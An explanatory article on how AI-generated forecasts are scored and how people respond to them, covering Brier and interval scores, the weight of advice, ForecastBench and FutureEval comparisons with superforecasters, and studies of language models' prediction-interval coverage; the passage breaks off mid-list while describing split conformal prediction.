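# How people respond to AI-generated forecasts presented as points or as distributions

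## What a forecast can state and how a response to it is measured

A forecast is a claim about something nobody can observe yet, such as next month's inflation, the result of an election or the number of coats a shop will sell this winter. People have long made forecasts either by fitting statistical models to past figures or by using their judgement to weigh evidence. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make the second kind of forecast at scale. They read news and documents, reason about them in prose and then give a number.

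Statisticians have long argued that a forecast should not be a single number alone. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, hold that a forecast should be a probability distribution, because a good forecast includes a measure of its own uncertainty. Single values are still often used, for reasons that Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, says include reporting requirements, communication and tradition. Anyone who presents AI forecasts to people has to choose one format or combine them, and a sensible choice depends on how readers use each.

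### The formats

Suppose a good forecaster thinks a shop is equally likely to sell 60, 80, 100, 140 or 220 winter coats this season. A *predictive distribution* gives the probability of every possible outcome, which here is 20% for each of the five numbers.

A *point forecast* gives one value, such as "100 coats will sell", and somebody has to choose which value. The median of the distribution is 100, with as much chance above it as below. The mean is 120 because the one very good season raises it, although the forecaster doesn't think selling 120 is possible. Both numbers are valid summaries of the same belief. Gneiting argues that a request for the "best prediction" has no definite meaning until somebody names the feature they want or the penalty for errors, since different decisions require different numbers.

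A *prediction interval* is a range that contains the outcome with a stated probability. Psychologists often call it a "confidence interval". The range from 80 to 140 contains three of the five outcomes, so it is a 60% interval, with a 20% chance left over on each side. The range from 60 to 100 is also a 60% interval, so a forecaster could truthfully quote it while leaving out both of the good seasons. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) showed some participants only a statistical model's best guess for an American football game, 45 total points. Other participants saw the same best guess and read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

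An *event probability* is the stated chance that a yes-or-no event happens. In the coat shop's distribution, the probability of selling at least 100 coats is 60%, since three of the five outcomes qualify. Although this is a single number, like a point forecast, it is a full distribution, because a 60% chance of yes fixes the chance of no at 40%. A user who demands "just one number" about coat sales is therefore asking for a point forecast instead of a distribution, while a user who demands it about an event already has one number and is in effect asking for a yes or no.

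In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) formally describe a forecaster as holding a probability distribution for an unobserved target, given only the information available before the outcome. A point forecast summarizes that distribution, and numerical forecasts and event probabilities are two forms of output for the same underlying problem.

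### Calibration, sharpness and overconfidence

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance, it should rain on about 30% of those days. For ranges, the matching quantity is *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated prediction intervals. If a chain has a hundred shops, each with its own 60% interval for coat sales, sales at about sixty of them should fall inside their intervals. A single forecast can rarely show good or bad calibration, because one shop's sales can fall outside a sound 60% interval.

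Calibration is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it by being vague. *Sharpness* is how narrow or decisive a forecast is, whether or not it is right. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates the difference with a simulated weather record. The average changes daily, and each day's outcome scatters around that day's average. An ideal forecaster knows the day's average. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run record and issues the same wide distribution every day. Both forecasters' 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time, but the climatological ones are about 1.4 times as wide. Gneiting and colleagues therefore want forecasts to be as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

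*Overconfidence* means giving probabilities that are too extreme, or intervals that are too narrow, for the forecaster's real accuracy. A forecaster who called 80 to 140 coats an 80% interval would be overconfident, since that range contains only 60% of the probability. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), by a US Weather Bureau statistician, tabulates 85 probability forecasts of rain. When the stated chance was 80% or more, rain fell half the time. Overconfidence complicates the choice of display because a reader can see at once how sharp a forecast is but can judge its calibration only after many outcomes.

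### The Brier score and why it rewards honesty

Brier's lasting contribution was a score that counts both qualities together. In its modern form the *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not", averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.8 scores

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens,
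(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

A forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, gives this score as a yardstick. Brier's original version added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires knowing which version each paper uses.

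The score also has a property that makes it hard to game. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the one they state. Then

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's statement has no effect on q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, only when the stated probability p equals the belief q. So the best policy is to state the belief. Brier thought that a forecaster who tried to beat the system with zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself". For someone who believes 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, while a flat "yes" gives 0.20 and stating 50% gives 0.25. The flat "yes" scores better than 0.8 four times out of five (0 against 0.04), but its expected score is worse because it scores 1 instead of 0.64 the fifth time.

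Gneiting and Raftery call a score *strictly proper* if a forecaster can expect to do best on it only by reporting what they believe. Many natural-looking scores are not strictly proper. If the score were the plain gap instead of the squared gap, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting honestly and 0.20 for claiming certainty, so the score would reward overconfidence.

For a quantity such as coat sales, one proper score for a whole distribution is the *continuous ranked probability score*. It is the average distance between the forecast's possible outcomes and the real one, minus half the average distance between two outcomes drawn from the forecast. Lower scores are better. If the shop sells 100 coats, the five-outcome distribution scores 13.6 and the point forecast "100" scores 0. If it sells 220, the distribution scores 69.6 and the point forecast scores 120. Averaged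 over the five seasons, the distribution scores better, at 30.4 against 44. For a point forecast, which puts all the probability on one value, the score equals the absolute error. Prediction intervals have their own proper score, the interval score, which penalizes width as well as misses.

### How a language model arrives at its number

A typical forecasting system gives a model a question and a search tool. The model searches, reads, decides whether to search again, writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* that such agents, including ones running on GPT-5.4, list the evidence and weigh it in prose, then give a probability without explicitly calculating it from that evidence. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured their system's Brier score on 64 prediction-market questions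 as 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. Repeated runs on one question give different probabilities because the model samples its words at random and its searches turn up different pages, so developers average several runs. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that this helps because the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of its members minus their variance. If two runs give 0.6 and 0.9 and the event happens, their scores average 0.085, but their mean of 0.75 scores 0.0625. In Alur and colleagues' tests, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140.

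A final adjustment often follows. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% when 85% would be right, so their system moves the final probability away from 50%. Under their formula, 60% becomes about 67%. The user therefore sees a number produced by several steps, which may not match the output of any single run.

Numerical forecasts go through much the same steps. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) samples a model five times and takes the median, both for the probability of each outcome of a company takeover and for the number of days until the deal completes. The five runs share one model and one set of documents, so they can agree closely on a date that is very uncertain, and their spread is not a predictive distribution.

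### Measuring what people do with it

Most experiments on advice share a simple design. A person makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. *Deference* is how far the person moves to, or adopts, the forecast they are shown. When the answer is a choice between options, researchers can count how often people switch to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, that count does not carry over, and the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

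weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A shopkeeper who first guesses 50 coats, sees a forecast of 100 and settles on 75 has closed half the gap, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 1 means the person fully adopted the forecast, 0 means they ignored it, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

The formula gives extreme or undefined values when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the divisor is then tiny or zero. Researchers drop such cases and cap extreme values, but their rules differ. Gaertig and Simmons capped weights at −1 and 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) limited them to between 0 and 1 and left out rounds where the first estimate and the advice were less than five units apart. The method of combining rounds mattered even more. Averaging person by person gave a weight of 0.38 for an "enterprise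 AI" and 0.41 for a "personal AI". Fitting a single weight to all the rounds together, which gives more influence to rounds with large gaps, produced 0.65 and 0.55. This reversed the order, though the fitted weights are too uncertain for either order to be secure. Two studies that report weights of 0.4 and 0.6 may therefore have observed the same behaviour and calculated the weight differently.

The weight of advice measures how far the centre of a person's belief moves, but not how the width changes. If a shopkeeper guesses 100 coats and then reads a forecast of 100 coats, the weight of advice is undefined, yet the shopkeeper may become far more certain. To measure this change, researchers have to ask for probabilities or ranges before and after the forecast and score their calibration as they would score the AI's. For example, the shopkeeper may now be 90% sure of selling between 90 and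 110 coats, when the distribution puts the chance at 20%.

*Decision loss* is how much less a choice earns, once the outcome is known, than the best choice given the forecast. Suppose an extra sales assistant costs the shop 300 dollars for the season and brings in 1,000 dollars if sales reach 140 coats, but nothing otherwise. The forecast gives a 40% chance of reaching 140, so hiring gains the shop 100 dollars on average. A shopkeeper who saw only "100 coats" would probably not hire. If 140 coats sell, that choice loses 700 dollars. If 100 sell, it saves 300 by luck. Over many such seasons, the loss averages 100 dollars per season.

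Deferring more to advice can lead to worse decisions, partly because the advice may be bad. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, the advice on baseball games was a random number, and participants' own guesses were closer to the truth. Adding an interval to the number raised how often participants chose the advice from 31.1% to 35.4%, though most of them would have done better to ignore it.

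The less obvious reason, which holds even when the advice is good, is that people can follow it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and splits the shortfall into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on six, and an ideal reasoner could tell which six from the details of each question, and so answer all ten correctly. Someone who follows the AI exactly six times has no reliance loss. But if the AI was wrong on two of those six, the person ends with six correct answers, the same as someone who always followed the AI. The four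 answers lost relative to the ideal reasoner are all discrimination loss.

Experiments have found this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants acted appropriately, meaning they followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, in 61.8% of trials with a plain display of the AI's recommendation and in 66.9% with the most detailed display. The gain came from following the AI more often when it was right. Participants got no better at spotting its errors, and about two thirds of all overrides rejected correct advice. If the AI had been less accurate, following it more often could have made their decisions worse.

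## Checking how accurate the AI is on yes-or-no questions

Anyone who shows people an AI's event probabilities needs to know how accurate its past forecasts have been. Two organisations run continuing tests in which AI systems and very accurate human forecasters answer questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows. By December 2026 the best AI systems had become about as accurate as those forecasters, but not clearly more accurate in either test. Both tests cover a fairly narrow range of questions.

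### How ForecastBench scores a forecaster

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes the design. Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are *market questions*, such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, taken from sites where people already forecast the event. On Polymarket people bet money, and the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the event happens works as a probability. On Metaculus they submit probabilities directly. The other half are *dataset questions*, such as whether a Federal Reserve measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year's time, which software generates from templates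 and public data series. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

The superforecasters took part once, in July 2024, and newer AI systems answer different questions. Raw Brier scores would favor whoever got the easier set, so the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question on the main leaderboard, that estimate is the squared error of the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recomputes the superforecasters' result from the published data. On the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, their Brier score is 0.0830 and the market's is 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, which means they were more accurate than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model that splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question, then subtracts the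 second part.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown these results as a *Brier Index*, where higher is better. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes 50 as an uninformed guess and 100 as perfect. The institute first adds back the average difficulty of all the questions, then calculates

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √score).

For the superforecasters' market questions in August 2026, the score was −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6. The same forecasts had an index of 80.3 in April. The index fell because the pool of resolved market questions had become harder, which raised the amount the institute adds back. Index values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day.

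### Level with the superforecasters

In October 2025 the best language model on the main leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against the superforecasters' 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and projected that models would catch up in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came out in July 2026, four months before that date. The company Cassi AI had the top AI entry. Its system generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before giving a final probability.

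The institute found Cassi's system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time (a p-value of 0.41). The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equal accuracy, and an entry at 0.14 could well be somewhat worse than the superforecasters. The institute called the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

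Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first time the institute had seen an AI system do so. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, but models can look up long data series and work out base rates much faster than people can. The institute gives more weight to market questions because they often require judgement about one-off events.

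### Head-to-head results on fresh questions

Metaculus runs a test called FutureEval that avoids comparing forecasters across different years. Each season, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on Metaculus, answer the same new questions as a large field of AI bots. Metaculus forms a bot team from the ten bots that do best on questions the professionals don't get, so a bot can't make the team through luck on the shared questions. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The professionals have three days and can discuss one another's forecasts. The bots have an hour and a half and can't see what the professionals said.

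When an event happens, the *head-to-head score* is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. If the professionals gave 80%, the bots would score −20 for giving 65.5% and −0.25 for giving 79.8%. Metaculus published results for the seasons up to spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) added the latest season on 1 December.

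| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of 0.26 or more about 93.5% of the time. A modest real difference is still possible, because scores vary a lot from question to question. In spring, the average across 99 shared questions was uncertain by 3.6 points in either direction. With that much variation, Metaculus would need more than 800 questions to distinguish a 1.25-point lead from zero.

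The best individual professionals still do better than any single bot. In summer, four of the ten professionals scored above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. It took a team of ten bots to nearly tie with the professional team, but someone who buys one forecasting tool gets only one bot. In spring, the top bot on its own scored −4.51 against the professional team. Adding more bots helps only up to a point, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

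The averages also mix question types. In spring the bots trailed by 2.51 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions and led by 3.47 on numerical ones, so their record on yes-or-no questions is slightly worse than their overall average. Metaculus warns that both samples are small.

An AI has also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). This is weaker evidence. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written while five bots were in the Cup's top ten, calls such standings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

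### Why the parity claim is in dispute

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, is the most persistent critic of the ForecastBench claim. Its *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with human forecasts collected once, in July 2024. The superforecasters in that sample worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas the company's own teams discuss and update theirs. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people forecast each question, compared with sixteen or more in its basic client projects, and that AI developers now know which data series the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them.

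These are fair criticisms of ForecastBench, and the institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. They matter less for the broader conclusion, because FutureEval has current professionals confer on the same questions as the bots, and it too found almost no gap. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's results as a case of professionals leading "by a large margin", which was true through mid-2025 but not in the two 2026 seasons. FutureEval questions resolve within months, however, so they can't show how a team would compare with AI after revising a forecast for a year or more. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

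Another objection is that, with enough AI entries, one would eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who expected this. Something like it happened in spring 2026. In March, four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, but by April three of them had fallen below as more questions resolved. The institute makes entrants wait 50 days before they join the main leaderboard, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Luck is a poor explanation for the FutureEval result, because Metaculus chooses the bot team before looking at the shared questions.

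The hardest objection to answer is that a good score on market questions could reflect the skill of the people trading in the market rather than the AI's. On the main leaderboard, each market question comes with the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated this price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

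Dominus measured how much each of 527 entries added to the market's forecast. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because with this many entries, some will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A forecaster who submitted the price from the question sheet would have an index of 70.93. Cassi's system scored 5.67 points above that, and the superforecasters 4.67 points above it.

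The test compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due. Dominus describes the result as a failure to beat the older price that forecasters were shown, which would be an easier test. The newer price has a Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843 for the older one, so an entry could improve on the price it saw and still fail. Systems with a search tool might also have looked up the newer price, but the data don't show which of them did.

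The superforecasters also saw the older price and also fail the corrected test, so the analysis doesn't show that AI forecasts worse than people. But it does mean that the market half of ForecastBench is of limited use to someone whose question has no market. The institute runs its own plain models with and without the price, and Dominus calculates that they score 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. A constant forecast of 50% would score 50. These models have no search tool, so a full forecasting system should do better.

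Where a busy market exists, a user may gain little from the AI. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. In one case the system's explanation was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so a user could have read the market price directly.

### What to check in a particular tool

Developers often report accuracy from *backtests*, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened. Backtests are quick, but the answers can leak, because the model may have read about the event during training or its search may return a page written or edited afterwards. Alur and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters, on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved. They estimated that leakage affected 1.65% of their search results, a small share that could still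 matter because the lead was also small. Their live test avoided leakage, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

Training cutoffs, the dates after which a model has seen no data, are easy to get wrong. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions and treated those that resolved on or after June 30, 2025 as unseen. But their table lists cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four Claude models, so some of the "unseen" outcomes may have been in the training data. Checking a vendor's accuracy claim therefore requires the cutoff of the exact model and the date when each question resolved. This problem doesn't arise if the vendor recorded its forecasts before the outcomes.

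Li and colleagues' results also show how far an ordinary model can fall short of the top systems on the leaderboards. Their models saw only the question, with no search and no price. The Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later questions. A constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes scored 0.216, so reading the question improved the score by only about 0.03. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

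A search tool and several runs improve a model's forecasts, but specialised systems still do better. Metaculus enters its own bots in FutureEval, all using the same short prompt, a news search and an average over five runs. The best of them placed second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, because other developers had built better systems around the models. In all eight pairs that Metaculus compared, a model with more reasoning effort beat the same model with less. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems. The estimate is rough, but it gives users reason not to assume that a general chatbot would match Cassi's record.

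The topic can matter more than the choice of model. In Li and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on geopolitics. There were only 34 geopolitics questions, so neither geopolitics score is reliable, and the scores don't show which topics suit AI in general. ForecastBench's questions may also differ from a user's, since about half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little to forecast.

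A user can get more relevant evidence by keeping a log of the tool's forecasts on their own kind of question. Suppose a firm uses the tool to forecast whether clients will renew their contracts, and 30% of them do. Always forecasting 30% earns a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A tool that scores 0.20 is much better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25, but only slightly better than using the firm's own renewal rate. The log should also include any available market prices or existing forecasts. It may need to cover many questions, since even 99 weren't enough to separate two good forecasters in the FutureEval figures.

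AI has hardly any track record on some kinds of question, including *conditional forecasts*, which give the chance of one event if another happens. People making decisions often want these forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before his report, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there think AI is still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expect gradual improvement and hope to have a better measure within months.

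Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer a decision-maker's question. Alexander's example is the chance of a bad economy if the Democrats win an election. That chance could be high because a bad economy helped them win, and then the forecast gives no reason to vote against them. The voter wants to know the effect of the win, but we can't observe what would have happened without it. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI systems on a strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

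Alexander says top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence of bias than a single miss, so a user who asks an AI how fast AI will advance should allow for an underestimate.

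## Checking whether the AI's ranges hold the outcome as often as they claim

A tool can be accurate on yes-or-no questions and still give bad ranges, so anyone who needs a number, such as how many coats to order, has to check the ranges separately. The first thing to check is coverage, the share of ranges that hold the outcome, which takes many outcomes to measure. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 unrelated 80% ranges, usually between 72 and 88 of them will hold the outcome. So 100 outcomes are enough to detect a tool with 60% coverage, but not to distinguish 75% from 80%.

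Coverage is also easy to fake. A forecaster could reach 80% coverage by stating "zero to a million coats" for four shops out of five and a range too narrow to hold the outcome for the fifth. A useful check also has to account for how wide the ranges are.

### The interval score

The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

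score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside the range.

Here α is the stated probability that the outcome falls outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each coat of width adds 1 to the score, and each coat by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 10. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two forecasters each give a range labelled 80% for sales at the shop that is equally likely to sell 60, 80, 100, 140 or 220 coats.

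| Coats sold | Score of "80 to 140" | Score of "60 to 220" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 + 10 × 20 = 260 | 160 |
| 80 | 60 | 160 |
| 100 | 60 | 160 |
| 140 | 60 | 160 |
| 220 | 60 + 10 × 80 = 860 | 160 |
| Average | 260 | 160 |

The narrow range scores better in three seasons out of five, but its misses add so much to its score that the wide range does better on average. Raising the top end by one coat always adds 1 to the score but takes off 10 whenever sales go higher, so it improves the average score as long as the chance of higher sales is above 10%. The chance of selling 220 coats is 20%, so the top end belongs at 220. By the same reasoning, the bottom end belongs at 60.

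The score therefore favors a range that leaves out no more than 10% of the probability on each side. A range from 60 to 140 holds exactly 80% of the probability but scores 240, because it leaves out the one very good season.

### Ranges for a thousand questions from the news

For *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) generated 1,000 numerical questions from news articles, such as how far silver supply would fall short of demand in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. Eleven models could search about 320,000 articles from earlier in 2025 before giving a 90% range for each answer.

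No model's 90% ranges contained the answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance accounts for only about two points either way.

Coverage also got worse as the quantities got larger. When the true answer was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges held it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, most models' ranges held it less than 65% of the time, and several held it less than half the time.

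Qin and Andriushchenko also calculated the interval score on a log scale, so that being off by a factor of two counts the same whether the answer is in the dozens or the millions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored poorly because its ranges, though fairly wide, still missed 32% of the answers. GPT-5.1 scored better than GPT-5.4 although its coverage was slightly lower (74.6%), so its ranges were more useful overall.

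The wording of the request also affects coverage. When the researchers left the 90% out of the prompt and let the model choose its own confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. This is a reason for users to name the level they want. Asking for a higher level adds less protection than it seems to, because coverage for the three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at 80%, 90% and 95% fell further below the requested level as that level rose.

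Some of the questions may be too easy. One published example asks how much climate finance rich countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, an amount they had settled at a UN summit in November 2024. A model could answer that from memory, so coverage on genuine forecasts may be even lower than these figures.

### Ranges for the results of economics experiments

Language models have done much better in economics. Economists often register a description of an experiment before they have its results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models such descriptions and asked how large each effect would be, for example how much an AI tutor would raise test scores. Vivalt expressed the effects in standard deviations to put different outcomes on one scale, and kept only papers whose results came out after each model's training cutoff,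 which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

The models gave 10th and 90th percentiles, which make an 80% range. For five of the six models, these ranges held between 74.7% and 82.9% of the reported effects. GPT-5.1's ranges held 65.3%, and it was the only model whose coverage differed from 80% by more than chance could explain. The evidence that the other five are well calibrated is weaker than it would be with 1,459 independent questions, because forecasts of results from the same paper tend to miss together. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was tested on only 21 papers.

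When Vivalt sorted the questions into five groups by the width of the AI's ranges, the groups with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a user can tell from the width which forecasts to rely on less. Qin and Andriushchenko found the same tendency in all their models, although its strength varied a lot.

A range can also change which option looks best. Vivalt ranked the questions by the models' mean forecast and again by their 90th percentile. Switching from the mean to the 90th percentile would change between 21.2% and 39.6% of the picks in the top tenth. Suppose a foundation wants to pilot a few programmes and drop the ones that fail. A programme with a mean forecast of 0.08 and a 90th percentile of 0.40 may be a better bet than one with 0.10 and 0.15, and the point forecasts alone would not show this. But a high 90th percentile can also come from a small and noisy study, and Vivalt's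 comparison leaves out programme costs.

### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 took both tests. In each, GPT-5.1's ranges held the outcome about 15 percentage points less often than claimed. Claude Opus 4.6's ranges fell 16 points short on the news questions but came within about five points of the claimed rate on the economics questions. Newer models may well do better, but model generation can't fully explain the different results, since Claude Opus 4.6 gave sound ranges in one test and overconfident ones in the other.

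Part of the difference arises because an 80% range needs to hold the outcome less often than a 90% range. This can't explain all of it, because the models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at 80% also gave ranges that held the outcome less than 80% of the time.

Search tools don't explain it either. Vivalt's models had no search tools, while the models answering the news questions had them, and search helped the weaker open models most. Search can also make estimates worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate existing statistics, such as rates of high blood pressure in a given country. In a small side test, web search more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error.

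More reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage on the news questions from 65% to 73% but had no consistent effect on GPT-5.1, and Hobor and colleagues found no overall benefit. Vivalt mostly ran the models at their highest effort settings, which may have helped a little.

The difference in subject matter is probably the main reason. Most effects in economics experiments are a small fraction of a standard deviation, so a model trained on many such studies can estimate roughly how large a new effect will be. Much of the remaining spread is sampling noise, which a model can estimate from the planned number of participants, and Vivalt's prompt told the models to allow for it. The news questions had no common scale and nothing like a participant count from which to estimate the size of the error. For questions like "how many will there be?", users can expect results closer to Qin and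 Andriushchenko's.

### Newer models and quantities that grow fast

The most recent test of ranges uses simulated worlds, where researchers can see the true distribution of outcomes. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) played eight games of the strategy game Freeciv up to turn 60, then replayed each one 1,000 times from that point with different random numbers. They gave 24 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a written report on each game at turn 60 and asked for percentiles of quantities such as population later in the game. The ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should have held 90% of the replayed outcomes, but they held between 22% and 77%.

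Lee and colleagues put the models at a disadvantage by running them at the lowest reasoning setting available and giving them a report with no map, so part of the shortfall comes from information the models lacked. Even so, a simple rule that added the typical change from the other games to the current value did far better than every model. A user who has past outcomes from similar cases can compare an AI's ranges with those from a rule of this kind.

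The ranges also tended to be too low. Outcomes should exceed an accurate 75th percentile 25% of the time, but 150 turns ahead they did so 55.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same error in historical US measles data, where cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82.3% of the time.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, studied quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, such as epidemics, house prices in a bubble and hyperinflation. More capable models gave worse distributions for distant dates because they extrapolated the growth and set the 90th percentile too high. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation, but its medians were still about seven million times too high.

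Both papers use the same measles records, but one finds the upper percentiles too low and the other finds them too high. Both could be true if most outcomes land above the range while a few forecasts are so far too high that they dominate the average error, but neither paper tests this. In the strategy game, more capable models did worse on long-range forecasts in May but better at every distance in November, when the models and questions were different. So users can't safely apply a fixed correction, such as always raising the top end of the range.

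Merrill and colleagues also show why a good record on yes-or-no forecasts doesn't establish that a model's ranges are reliable. When they converted the models' distributions for the game into yes-or-no forecasts about a single threshold, the more capable models scored better. Those models scored worse on the whole distribution, because that score also counts how far off the top end is, which a single threshold doesn't measure.

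### Repairing the ranges

Developers can train models for better calibration, but a user can also correct a finished tool from outside, given a record of its past forecasts. The usual method is *split conformal prediction*. "Split" means that the cases behind the correction must be ones the forecaster didn't learn from. Hobor and colleagues used a version that works like this for an 80% range:

1. Collect past forecasts with known outcomes. Suppose a chain of coat shops has nine, each with a point forecast and a range.
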